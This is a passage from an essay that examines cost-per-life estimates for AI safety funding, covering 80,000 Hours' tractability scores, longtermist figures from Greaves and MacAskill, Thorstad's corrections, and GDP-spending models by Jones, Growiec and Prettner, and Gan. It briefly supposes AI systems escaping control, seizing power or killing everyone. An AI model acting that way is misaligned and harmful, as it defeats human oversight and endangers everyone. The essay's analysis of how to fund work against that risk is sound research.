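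A commenter on that post called the logarithmic model "essentially an ignorance prior" and said people should abandon it once they know something about the problem. In the commenter's example, the COVID vaccine, raising funding from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for getting doses to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have mattered a great deal. A formula that favours neglected problems would have given the second million a far higher score than the second hundred billion.

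For AI, the 1% estimate can't hold over a very wide range of spending. It takes about 20 doublings to get from $100 million to $100 trillion a year. If each doubling removed 1% of the remaining risk, spending nearly everything the world produces would remove only about 18% of it. That would make sense if research couldn't reduce most of the risk, but few people who fund the research seem to believe that. The 1% is more plausible as a guess about the next doubling or two. Getting from $100 million to $1 billion takes 3.3 doublings, so the $87 figure already depends on extending the guess somewhat.

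Diminishing returns also depend on earlier funders having taken the best opportunities. They may have chosen badly, or the best opportunities may not have existed yet. Hilton wrote in 2022 that AI safety had few senior people who could mentor newcomers, because the field had barely existed ten years earlier. Money spent training some of those mentors would have made later money more useful. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns can increase at very small scales, but expects this more often within organisations than across whole problems.

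### Where the 1% comes from

80,000 Hours says that solvability scores for problems that need new techniques are usually judgement calls, ideally informed by a survey of experts. Its 1% score for AI stayed the same when the spending figure rose from $10 million to $100 million. This would happen if returns were logarithmic, but also if 80,000 Hours had not updated an old guess. The current profile cites a 2023 survey in which most AI researchers considered alignment harder than other problems in AI. This is a reason for pessimism, but it doesn't show what share of the risk another doubling of spending would remove.

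The argument for a narrow range of tractability is meant to limit how wrong such a guess can be. It assumes that a typical problem has a 10% chance of being solved when resources double. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10%. The post's author thinks humanity would do better than that even on a Mars colony or the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. A problem ten times easier than the typical one would be solved by a single doubling, and such opportunities are rare. Most problems should therefore have between a 1% and 100% chance of being solved per doubling, whereas 80,000 Hours' scoring scale goes down to 0.01%.

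The 1% estimate for AI is at the bottom of that range. If the argument applies to alignment, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, and $87 is close to the most a life could cost on the other assumptions. But the argument doesn't apply to problems that can't be solved even in theory, problems for which nobody has a plan of attack, or problems whose returns are far from logarithmic. Some researchers think nobody has a plan of attack for alignment. A reader of the post cited a report that staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Salamon's Singularity Institute, saw no promising way to approach the core of the problem. If they are right, the argument doesn't rule out 0.1% per doubling, or $870 a life.

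The author and a commenter also disagreed about how to interpret past failure. The author imagined a high-school student who has worked on a problem of unknown difficulty for 100 hours without solving it, and put the chance of success in the next 100 hours at probably more than 1%. The commenter thought less than 1% could be reasonable if the student had tried every tool they knew and couldn't learn new ones, because failed effort is evidence of difficulty. The author wavered, conceded that the chance could fall below 1% for some problems, and was unsure which kind of student a research field resembles. Alignment researchers can learn new methods and run experiments on new AI models, so they seem more like the student who can still learn, but years of work without a solution should still count as some evidence that the problem is hard.

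Solvability scores also can't be negative. The lowest score on the published scale, 0, still means that doubling the effort solves 0.01% of the problem, so work that made the danger worse would be scored as a small success. Another commenter cited Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, as saying that almost all the AI governance projects he examines are as likely to do harm as good.

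### Neglected because it is hard

People avoid some problems because progress looks unlikely. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and gets little direct research, partly because many scientists consider it very hard to slow. The organisation warns that neglect is a good sign only if others have bad reasons for avoiding the problem.

The formula can handle this if the analyst estimates solvability separately and honestly. If two problems are equally important and the next dollar does the same good on each, but one gets a thousandth of the money, that one must be a thousand times less tractable. An analyst who looks up its low budget but guesses an ordinary solvability score will credit the problem for being neglected without subtracting anything for the reason it is neglected. A commenter on the tractability post found one such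 reason when studying adaptation to extreme heat. The problem looked neglected, but the commenter couldn't find any organisations working on it that could take a donation.

Hilton's profile may double-count in a different way. He judged AI risk moderately tractable partly because the field was very young and had many avenues left to explore. But a young field has little money and few people, which already raises its neglectedness score. Under logarithmic returns, doubling a field's resources solves the same share of the problem whether the field is young or old, so being young should not raise its solvability score as well.

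AI risk may be neglected for both good and bad reasons. 80,000 Hours argues that markets and voters undervalue future generations, so people who care about them can find good opportunities that others have missed. This plausibly explains why past spending was low. But the remaining opportunities may be worse than the formula implies, because many researchers also thought alignment was hard or too early to study.

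### Benefits that come all at once

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, object to assuming that a little more money does a little more good. In their example, a farmer needs to move a rock that takes two people to lift. She achieves nothing alone, and if she judged a second worker's value by her own results, she would never hire anybody. They call this error myopic marginalism, and they find it in charity evaluators who predict the effect of the next dollar from the effects of earlier ones.

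Côté and Steuwer direct their argument at evaluators of aid charities, and their main cases are oppressive customs. Footbinding in China lasted about a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority of families had given it up. A campaign that persuaded slightly too few families would have appeared to achieve little, although a slightly larger one would have ended the practice. One fair way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which is the average of what a participant adds across all the orders in which the participants could have joined. If it takes two people to lift a rock, each gets half the credit. Côté and Steuwer accept this method in principle but say evaluators never have the information it requires.

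Alignment could work in the same way. A safety technique that blocks nine out of ten ways for an AI system to escape control might be worth little if the system can find the tenth. Most of the benefit would then come from the last piece of work, and the research would hardly ever be at a stage where "1% of the problem" was solved.

Expected value can account for a threshold even if nobody knows where it lies. If finishing a technique takes between $1 billion and $2 billion, with every amount equally likely, each extra $1 million in that range has a one in a thousand chance of completing it. The expected benefit then rises steadily with funding, even though the actual benefit arrives all at once. This reply depends on other funders bringing the total to around that level. If the technique needs $50 billion and the field will never raise more than $5 billion, the next million achieves nothing,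 and a formula based on proportional increases won't show this. The objection therefore matters most for donors who know something about the size of the task, which nobody has estimated for alignment with any confidence.

### The scores as a first filter

80,000 Hours calls the conversions from scores to results extremely approximate and doesn't ask readers to believe a figure like $9 a life. It prefers to compare problems with each other. It is reasonably confident in the order of two problems when their scores differ by four points or more, and it treats a gap of three points or less as a close call. It doesn't believe its largest gaps, which imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, partly because a very high score may be a mistake. Doubting extreme scores in this way is an informal version of shrinkage. The EA Forum reply described the ranking as partly an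 overall judgement.

Used this way, the scores can be useful despite large errors. Suppose each score has a 90% chance of being within one point of the truth, a factor of about three. The gap between two totals depends on six scores. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the gap should be within about 2.4 points of the true gap 90% of the time, so a four-point lead would be good evidence of a real difference. But if each score is uncertain by two points, the gap is uncertain by 4.9, and a four-point lead could easily be an error. The experts Hilton cited disagreed by a factor of 100 about the risk from AI, so two points either way is a reasonable allowance for that score.

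The filter also has to be applied again when spending changes. A thousandfold advantage over health in developing countries is worth six points. If the world spent about $10 million a year on AI risk when 80,000 Hours made that comparison, as in Wiblin's profile, growth to $1 billion has cut the lead by four points. With every other score held fixed, a lead of slightly more than six points would now be slightly more than two, which 80,000 Hours would treat as a close call. 80,000 Hours hasn't held the other scores fixed, since it now expects powerful AI sooner and thinks this probably raises the risk. But it hasn't published a new estimate of what doubling the effort would achieve.

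## A billion dollars for a 0.001% reduction in risk

The estimate of $87 a life, which follows from 80,000 Hours' figures, counts only the 8 billion people alive today. Many of the largest estimates also count people who don't exist yet. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2019 working paper, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that for a wide range of decisions the best option is among those with the best effects on the very distant future. Their main example is Shivani, an imaginary philanthropist who has $10,000 and wants to improve the world as much as possible.

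They ask the reader to suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted grants could lower the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%. This means 0.001 percentage points, or 1 chance in 100,000. They expect at least 1 quadrillion (10^15) people to live in the future, and they assume for simplicity that the effect is proportional to the money. The grants then save

10^15 × 0.00001 = 10 billion lives

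or ten lives per dollar. Shivani's $10,000 saves 100,000 lives, while the malaria charity they compare it with would save about three.

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of ten lives per dollar is close to Salamon's eight, but they assume that a dollar lowers the risk by about 100,000 times less than Salamon assumed, and they count over 100,000 times as many people.

### Counting future people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an earlier count of this kind in 2013. If Earth supported a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived for 100 years, there would be 10^16 lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Bostrom called this a conservative case because it leaves out space settlement and conscious software. Greaves and MacAskill get 10^15 by assuming ten times his population but only a 1% chance that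 humanity lasts the billion years.

Greaves and MacAskill's revised paper, *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), replaces the single estimate of the number of future people with three. The "restricted" estimate is 10^14, which is 10 billion people a century for a million years, all on Earth. The "low" estimate is 10^18, which requires only a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the solar system. The main estimate is 10^24, which they consider the least that anyone could reasonably expect. Both papers assume that $1 billion reduces the risk by 0.001 percentage points, so the table shows the effect of changing only the number of people.

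| People counted | Lives saved per $100 | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion alive today | 0.008 | $12,500 |
| 10^14 (2021, restricted) | 100 | $1 |
| 10^15 (2019) | 1,000 | 10 cents |
| 10^18 (2021, low) | 1 million | a hundredth of a cent |
| 10^24 (2021, main) | 1 trillion | a ten-billionth of a dollar |

The paper compares the grants with malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000. If only people alive today are counted, the grants save about a third as many lives per dollar as bednets. They break even at 25 billion people, and beyond that the result depends on how far into the future the analyst counts.

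The expected number of future people can be very large even if most futures are short, because a 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves it, while a small chance of an enormous population can multiply it many times over. By the paper's figures, the Milky Way could hold 10^36 lives, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of filling it is enough to produce the whole main estimate. Greaves and MacAskill included the restricted estimate because they sympathise with readers who don't want tiny chances of speculative futures to decide the matter.

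Some philosophers reject the count because they think failing to create happy people harms nobody. Greaves and MacAskill reply in part that an AI catastrophe need not involve extinction. An AI system that seized power, or a dictator who used one, might rule over a huge population for as long as civilisation lasts. How well those people live would matter even to someone who sees no value in creating them.

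### Where the 0.001% comes from

The 2019 paper gives no source for the 0.001%. The blog post *against longtermism* quotes a similar supposition from the paper, about grants to improve a future world government, as an example of its reasoning. Greaves and MacAskill accepted that people could dispute the numbers, but replied that their argument needs only one action with a reasonable chance of a lasting effect. A donor who can't find such an action, they said, could pay for research to look for one or save the money until one appears.

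Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) reused the figure in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, replacing dollars with pounds. With 10^14 future people, it implies that £10,000 does as much good as saving 10,000 lives. Their footnote for this claim cites the 2019 paper, where the figure is a supposition.

The 2021 revision derives the 0.001% by assuming at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming century and estimating that $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. A survey of 352 AI researchers provides some support for the 0.1%, as it gave a median of 5%. The paper cites nothing for the 1%, and says there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide estimates of the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

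The 1% may still be too low. If spending is already $1 billion a year, 80,000 Hours' figures imply an effect per dollar more than 100 times larger than a 0.001% reduction per billion. With 10^14 people at stake, the grants would still do as well as bednets even if the 0.001% were 4,000 times too high. Both estimates imply that a billion dollars would reduce the risk by at least 0.001%, but both are guesses.

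AI also matters more to the paper's case than its other examples do. On the restricted estimate, $100 spent on detecting asteroids saves 0.00003 lives, $100 spent on pandemics saves 0.02, and $100 spent on AI safety saves 100, compared with 0.025 for bednets. Greaves and MacAskill say their conclusion holds even on the restricted estimate, but of these three opportunities, only AI safety saves more lives than bednets, and it is the one for which they have the least evidence.

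The 2021 paper also calls neglectedness crucial to its argument. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was the only major foundation focusing on AI risk and spent under $30 million a year on it, so $1 billion was more than 30 years of its spending. It will probably commit $1 billion in 2026 alone, so unless better projects have appeared, the next billion should do less than the paper assumed. Greaves and MacAskill were unsure whether their view would still hold if the world spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney later wrote in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view.

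### Thorstad's corrections

The philosopher David Thorstad edited the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves and Jacob Barrett. He accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully and that donors should maximise expected value, but he objects to the arithmetic. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that estimates like these confuse two kinds of risk, ignore other dangers and assume populations that are unlikely to exist.

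The first mistake is to confuse the risk over all of history with the risk in one century. Bostrom's calculation gives someone who averts a catastrophe credit for all 10^16 future lives, as if nothing could go wrong afterwards. But a billion years is ten million centuries, and each has its own risk. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving them all, the risk would have to be below about 2 in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15–20% for this century, roughly 100,000 times higher. People today can reduce the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but have little control over it after that.

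Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, works out what follows, using a model that he credits to Toby Ord. Let r be the risk of extinction in every century, and v the value of each century that humanity survives. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gets the value of this century and the expected value of all later ones, which add up to v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. So the project adds

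fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out because, when it is higher, the project removes more danger but protects a future that is likely to be shorter. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would add only v, the value of a single century.

In Greaves and MacAskill's example, the grants lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points. If the total risk is 20% a century, the grants remove a fraction f = 0.00005 of it. With 10 billion lives in a century, they save 500,000 lives, at $2,000 each. This is still twice as cost-effective as bednets, but 2,000 times less cost-effective than the restricted estimate implied. The effect of the grants is also a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so a twofold advantage over bednets means little.

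If the risk stays at 1% a century, the cost is $100 a life. It falls to $10 at 0.1%, and to the original $1 only at 0.01%. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% risk from AI alone this century, so their $1 estimate holds only if later centuries are at least ten times safer than this one.

The $2,000 figure is also unfair to them, because it combines a pessimist's view of the total risk with their deliberately low figure for the risk from AI. A pessimist might think AI accounts for half of the 20%. If $1 billion still prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, it lowers the total risk by 0.1 percentage points and saves 50 million lives, at $20 each. Thorstad's formula removes the enormous population from the calculation, so the answer depends mainly on the 1%, which has no source.

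### Other dangers and smaller populations

Thorstad's second correction concerns background risk, the danger from everything the project doesn't address. He tests it on a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who supposed that $250 billion of spending on biosecurity would cut the risk of an extinction-level biological disaster by 1%. One of their models gave a price of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20% a century, the price rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If he also assumes that the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, it rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a total risk of 1% instead of 20%, that last range falls to between $1,800 and $5,000, still far more than the $100 or so that health charities spend to save a year of life.

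The same reasoning applies to alignment. If researchers make AI safe and an engineered virus kills everyone a century later, the research has saved one century of human life. Someone who thinks other catastrophes are more likely should therefore expect less benefit from preventing one caused by AI.

The third correction concerns population. Greaves and MacAskill multiply the number of people a place could support by the time people might live there. Demographers instead ask how many children people will have, and most expect the population to peak at no more than 12 billion by 2100 and then decline. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, which assumes that fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and finds that only 20 to 30 billion people are yet to be born, even if no catastrophe ever happens. If we count only those people, Greaves and MacAskill's grants save a life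 for $3,300 to $5,000, about the same cost as saving one with bednets.

This correction is weaker than it looks, because the estimate uses the expected number of people, which can be far higher than the most likely number. A reader who is 99% sure of the demographers' projection, but gives a 1% chance to 10^14 future people, should expect about 10^12, which lowers the cost to about $100 a life. Thorstad himself tells readers to allow for uncertainty in such long projections. He also notes that human fertility is weak evidence about digital minds, which people could program to value expansion. A sceptic can keep the expected number low only by being very confident that there will be no large future population.

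### If the danger is temporary

The risk may not stay at 20%. Many people who think it is high now also expect it to fall, because humanity has recently gained the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period the time of perils. If it ends soon, surviving this century could secure a very long future.

Thorstad models this with a risk of r for N centuries, including this one, and a lower risk s for ever after. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then adds

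fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is the gain during the dangerous centuries, and it can never exceed fv. The second multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century by the chance of surviving the other dangerous ones and by the value of the safe future that follows. Applying the formula to Greaves and MacAskill's grants, with r at 20% and 10 billion lives a century, gives these prices per life:

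| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | $120 | $12 | $1.25 |
| 5 centuries | $230 | $24 | $2.40 |
| 10 centuries | $560 | $72 | $7.40 |
| 20 centuries | $1,600 | $520 | $67 |
| 50 centuries | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,900 |

The reply therefore works only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of reaching safety, so the level of risk afterwards hardly matters.

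Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall and finds all of them inconclusive. One is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad finds no explanation of why this should happen quickly or how it would cut the risk so much. Thorstad also thinks that if countries came to care about everyone, not just their own citizens, the change would be far too small. India and China each already contain over 15% of the world's people, and even a country with only 5% would have just 20 times as many people to protect.

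A second reason is economic, and Thorstad thinks it is among the best. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. In his model, this spending can eventually push the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risk in this model comes from consumption, whereas the risks that pessimists fear most, from AI and engineered pandemics, grow with technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others.

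The third is space settlement. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop an AI system that had taken over the Earth. Colonies around other stars might be far enough away to offer real protection, but only after many millennia.

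Thorstad leaves out the argument that matters most for alignment, which is that a highly capable AI system that shared human goals might end the dangerous period by preventing wars, pandemics and the construction of hostile AI. He says it raises conceptual and empirical questions too difficult to address in one paper. If the argument is right, alignment research has an advantage over work on any other risk, because success would also reduce the others. But an expected-value estimate based on this argument needs another unmeasured input, the chance that aligned AI would make the world almost perfectly safe and keep it so for thousands of centuries.

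*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, points out that the risk need not be constant, and that even a constant risk could be much lower than he supposes. It quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to be nearly sure that humanity will survive for a billion years, or nearly sure that it won't. In Thorstad's model, a little doubt about later centuries makes a large difference. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 99% chance that the risk will stay at 20% and a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after this century. The grants then save a life for about $95 instead of $2,000, and more than 90% of the lives saved come from the scenario with a 1% chance.

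### Whether tiny probabilities should decide

Karnofsky's correction lowers the probability that a large claim is true. A separate question is whether to follow expected value when the probabilities are right but tiny and the possible benefits are vast. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument may depend on following it in such cases. Thornley's *Summary* of their 2021 paper describes the objection that society would be spending $1 billion on a 1-in-100,000 chance of making a difference. For Shivani's $10,000, the chance is 1 in 10 billion.

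Beckstead, Teruji Thomas and Hayden Wilkinson have made the main arguments for expected value. One starts with a swap most people would make, giving up a certain benefit for a 99.9% chance of one a thousand times as large. After about 11,500 such swaps, they would hold a 1-in-100,000 chance of an unimaginably large benefit. Anyone who refuses to end up there has to turn down at least one swap, although each looks like a good deal.

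Critics such as Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith think people may reasonably ignore probabilities below some threshold. They then have to say where the threshold lies and what it applies to. If the threshold is one in a million, a government could spend the $1 billion, but each of 100,000 donors with $10,000 would have to refuse, even though together they would fund the same work.

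## How much of GDP to spend on AI risk

Governments can spend $1 billion without relying on thousands of small donors, and they already have a way to value removing a small risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. American agencies use about $10 million when they set safety rules.

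In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies this value to AI, counting only people alive today. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones reasons that if the danger would arrive once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate, depending on how well the spending reduces the risk. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

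### Jones's model

In the model, a typical person has income y and splits it between consumption c and spending on safety x. They choose x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming c now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of the rest of the person's life if they survive, and β discounts V because it comes later. Spending is optimal when the benefit of the last dollar spent, through better odds of survival, equals the benefit of consuming that dollar instead.

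If people spend a share s of GDP every year for the T years before the danger arrives, the risk becomes

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)]

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of that risk, and one year's GDP would remove a fraction ξ of the removable part. If ξ is 50%, the first year's worth of GDP removes half of the removable risk, and the second removes half of the removable risk that is left.

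Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input from a range in which every value was equally likely:

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share that money can remove, φ | 50% | 0–100% |
| Fraction of that share removed by one year's GDP, ξ | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives, T | 10 | 5–20 |

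In the baseline case, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across the simulations, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP, and it is at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%. If the risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7% and the share of simulations where optimal spending is zero falls to 13%. Giving some weight to one future generation has a similar effect.

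The zeros come from combinations of low risk and ineffective spending. Jones's approximate rule is that the best budget is zero if ξ × T × W is less than 1, where W is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of income. At the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, it would be 0.6, and the best budget would be zero.

### Ten years of costs

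The T in that rule is hard to justify. Suppose everyone gives up one year's income, which Jones sets at the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. On the baseline inputs, this cuts a 1% risk by a quarter. At $10 million a life, the reduction is worth $25,000 a person, which is less than half of what it costs, and repeating the spending for ten years doesn't make it worthwhile.

The 15.8% result has the same problem. Ten years of spending at that rate costs each person about $88,000, and reducing the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000. The March 2025 version of the model appears to include ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year in the cost.

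If people in the model pay for all ten years, the best level of spending is zero at the baseline and in ten of the eleven variations that Jones tabulates. In the other variation, which gives weight to a future generation, the best level falls from 29.5% of GDP to about 2.7%.

Jones's conclusion could still be right if the risk is higher than his baseline. With the full cost included, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk and about 8% for a 5% risk. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But these results also depend on the assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and Jones cites no evidence for that. He told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

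### A planner who can buy certainty

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2026, first circulated in 2025) leaves out the effectiveness of spending. In its model, a benevolent planner compares two worlds in which AI has taken over all important decisions. In one, AI might kill everyone, while in the other it is certain to be safe but people give up a fixed share of their consumption every year, forever. The planner's willingness to pay is the share that makes the two worlds equally good.

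In their low-risk case, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone immediately and, if it doesn't, a 1% chance that it does so 50 years later. They conclude that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year to avoid this risk. Their results range from 12% to 98%, depending on how fast the economy grows and how much the planner discounts the future. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would pay 25%.

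The payments are so large partly because survivors get so rich. Growiec and Prettner assume for these calculations that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. For a chance p of immediate extinction, growth g and discount rate ρ, the share that the planner would pay is then

1 − exp(−p × (L + g/ρ))

L is the natural logarithm of the ratio of today's consumption to the level at which life is no better than death. Their results imply that L is about 10.8, which would mean that people today consume roughly 47,000 times that level. With a 10% risk, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would pay 1 − exp(−0.1 × 20.8), or 87.5% of consumption. The 20.8 is L plus 10, the growth rate divided by the discount rate, so nearly half of it comes from assuming that 30% growth continues forever.

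A planner with what they consider a more realistic aversion to risk would give up almost all consumption, or would refuse to build the AI unless the chance of immediate extinction was below 0.28%.

Growiec and Prettner link the low-risk case to Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the chance of such a catastrophe below 0.01%. But the case has two successive 1% chances, which make a risk of about 2%. This risk matches LeCun's figure only when multiplied by a 0.5% chance that AI ever takes over, and the planner pays as though it already has. If the planner has to pay before knowing whether a takeover will happen, the same method gives about 0.14% of consumption instead of 25%.

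The calculation also assumes that the planner's money removes the risk completely. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the 25% would fall to about 3%. Growiec and Prettner nevertheless conclude that the world is spending far too little on alignment research, without estimating what additional research would achieve.

Both models also assume that a misaligned superintelligence would be catastrophic. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, objects that even a very powerful AI with no concern for people might do better by trading with or taxing them, since it can't take what they haven't yet produced. If so, there is less risk to remove, although life under such an AI could still be bad.

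### How productive is safety research?

Two 2026 papers by the economist Li Gan address how much of GDP to spend on AI risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) acknowledges that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Gan treats research as building a stock of knowledge, S, that multiplies the danger from all later AI systems by e^(−S). Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger, but how fast S grows is unknown.

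To estimate how much research reduces the danger, Gan uses two judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's worked example, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if companies go at full speed for the 18 months after AI can fully automate software engineering, and about 40% if regulators limit the risk each company may take. Gan models the second case as a 12-month pause at the start. For the pause to help that much, each month of research at the usual level must remove 8.3% of all later danger. If the group had said 60% instead of 40%, the same method would give about 3.6%.

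Gan then asks how productive safety research must be for the model's regulator to keep two promises, which are to hold the monthly risk under a ceiling and to delay no advance in AI by more than 12 months. By the end, the most capable system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers must halve the danger 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, with all of a company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole task takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy.

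Spending the first year entirely on safety and then resuming development works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value, and at that level it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. A regulator relying on this plan needs evidence that productivity is above this minimum, not just a best guess or an average like Jones's, which mixes cases where large spending pays off with cases where no spending does.

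The second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines where the computing power for safety research should come from. It assumes that half of what a company normally learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of the amount used. Returns therefore diminish sharply, and doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Taking the computing power from customers, who lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, lowers a 75% risk of catastrophe to 51%, or a 25% risk to 14%.

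Gan says these numbers show what the AI Futures Project's judgements imply and are not estimates. The costs are also measured in lost services, without prices, so a funder can't convert them into dollars per life.

### What the next dollar buys

The value of a statistical life sets the highest price a government should pay to prevent a death. It doesn't show that any available programme can prevent one at that price. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an EA Forum post, overlooks this. It compares Jones's 1–8% of GDP with worldwide spending of just over $100 million in 2024 and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more. (The upper figure should be about 23,000, because 8% of American GDP is roughly $2.3 trillion.)

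Estimates of what the money would achieve differ greatly. With Jones's baseline inputs, removing the first 1% of the risk costs about $550 billion. 80,000 Hours' older estimate is that doubling the effort removes 1% of the risk, which would cost another $1 billion if yearly spending is already $1 billion.

Even if 80,000 Hours is right, the next dollar can be an excellent purchase while 8% of GDP is far too much. Suppose that the risk is 1%, as in Jones's baseline, and that each doubling of a year's spending removes 1% of it. One doubling then saves 34,000 of 340 million Americans in expectation, worth $340 billion at $10 million a life. Under logarithmic returns, one more dollar on top of existing spending S is worth $340 billion / (S × ln 2):

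| Existing yearly spending | Value of one more dollar |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | $490 |
| $10 billion | $49 |
| $290 billion (1% of US GDP) | $1.70 |
| $2.3 trillion (8% of US GDP) | 21 cents |

On these assumptions, the government should spend up to about $490 billion. If spending has to stay doubled for ten years to have that effect, the limit is $49 billion a year, or 0.17% of GDP. Both figures assume that returns stay logarithmic at spending levels far above any the field has experienced. A few thousand people now work on AI risk, so $290 billion a year would be on the order of $100 million for each of them.

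### Cheaper ways to save lives

A reader of the EA Forum post objected that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000. That is 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life in Jones's calculation, so the same money could save far more people with much less uncertainty. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was addressing policymakers and therefore followed standard government cost-benefit analysis, which values American lives as American agencies do.

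In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on preventing catastrophes. They argue that democratic governments can't base policy on the value of future generations, because the same reasoning would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do.

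The reply works for a government deciding how to protect its own citizens. If it values their lives at $10 million each, it shouldn't reject a programme that saves Americans for $1 million each just because people abroad could be saved more cheaply. The reply doesn't help a donor who can give to anyone, because that donor needs to know how much it costs to save a life through AI safety. On Jones's baseline inputs, saving the first lives costs about $16 million each if only Americans count, and about $700,000 each if American spending protects the whole world. With the same 1% risk, the whole world's population and $1 billion of existing spending, 80,000 Hours' estimate of the effect of doubling that spending implies a cost of about $870 per life. The charities' $5,000 per life lies between $870 and $700,000, so a donor's choice depends on whose guess about the productivity of research is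 closer to the truth.

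## Ranking threats by their estimated probability

However effective alignment research is, its value is proportional to the probability of an AI catastrophe. Many donors chose AI over other causes partly because an AI catastrophe seemed more likely than one from nuclear war or asteroids. This comparison is susceptible to the optimizer's curse, because a threat is more likely to rank first if its probability has been greatly overestimated.

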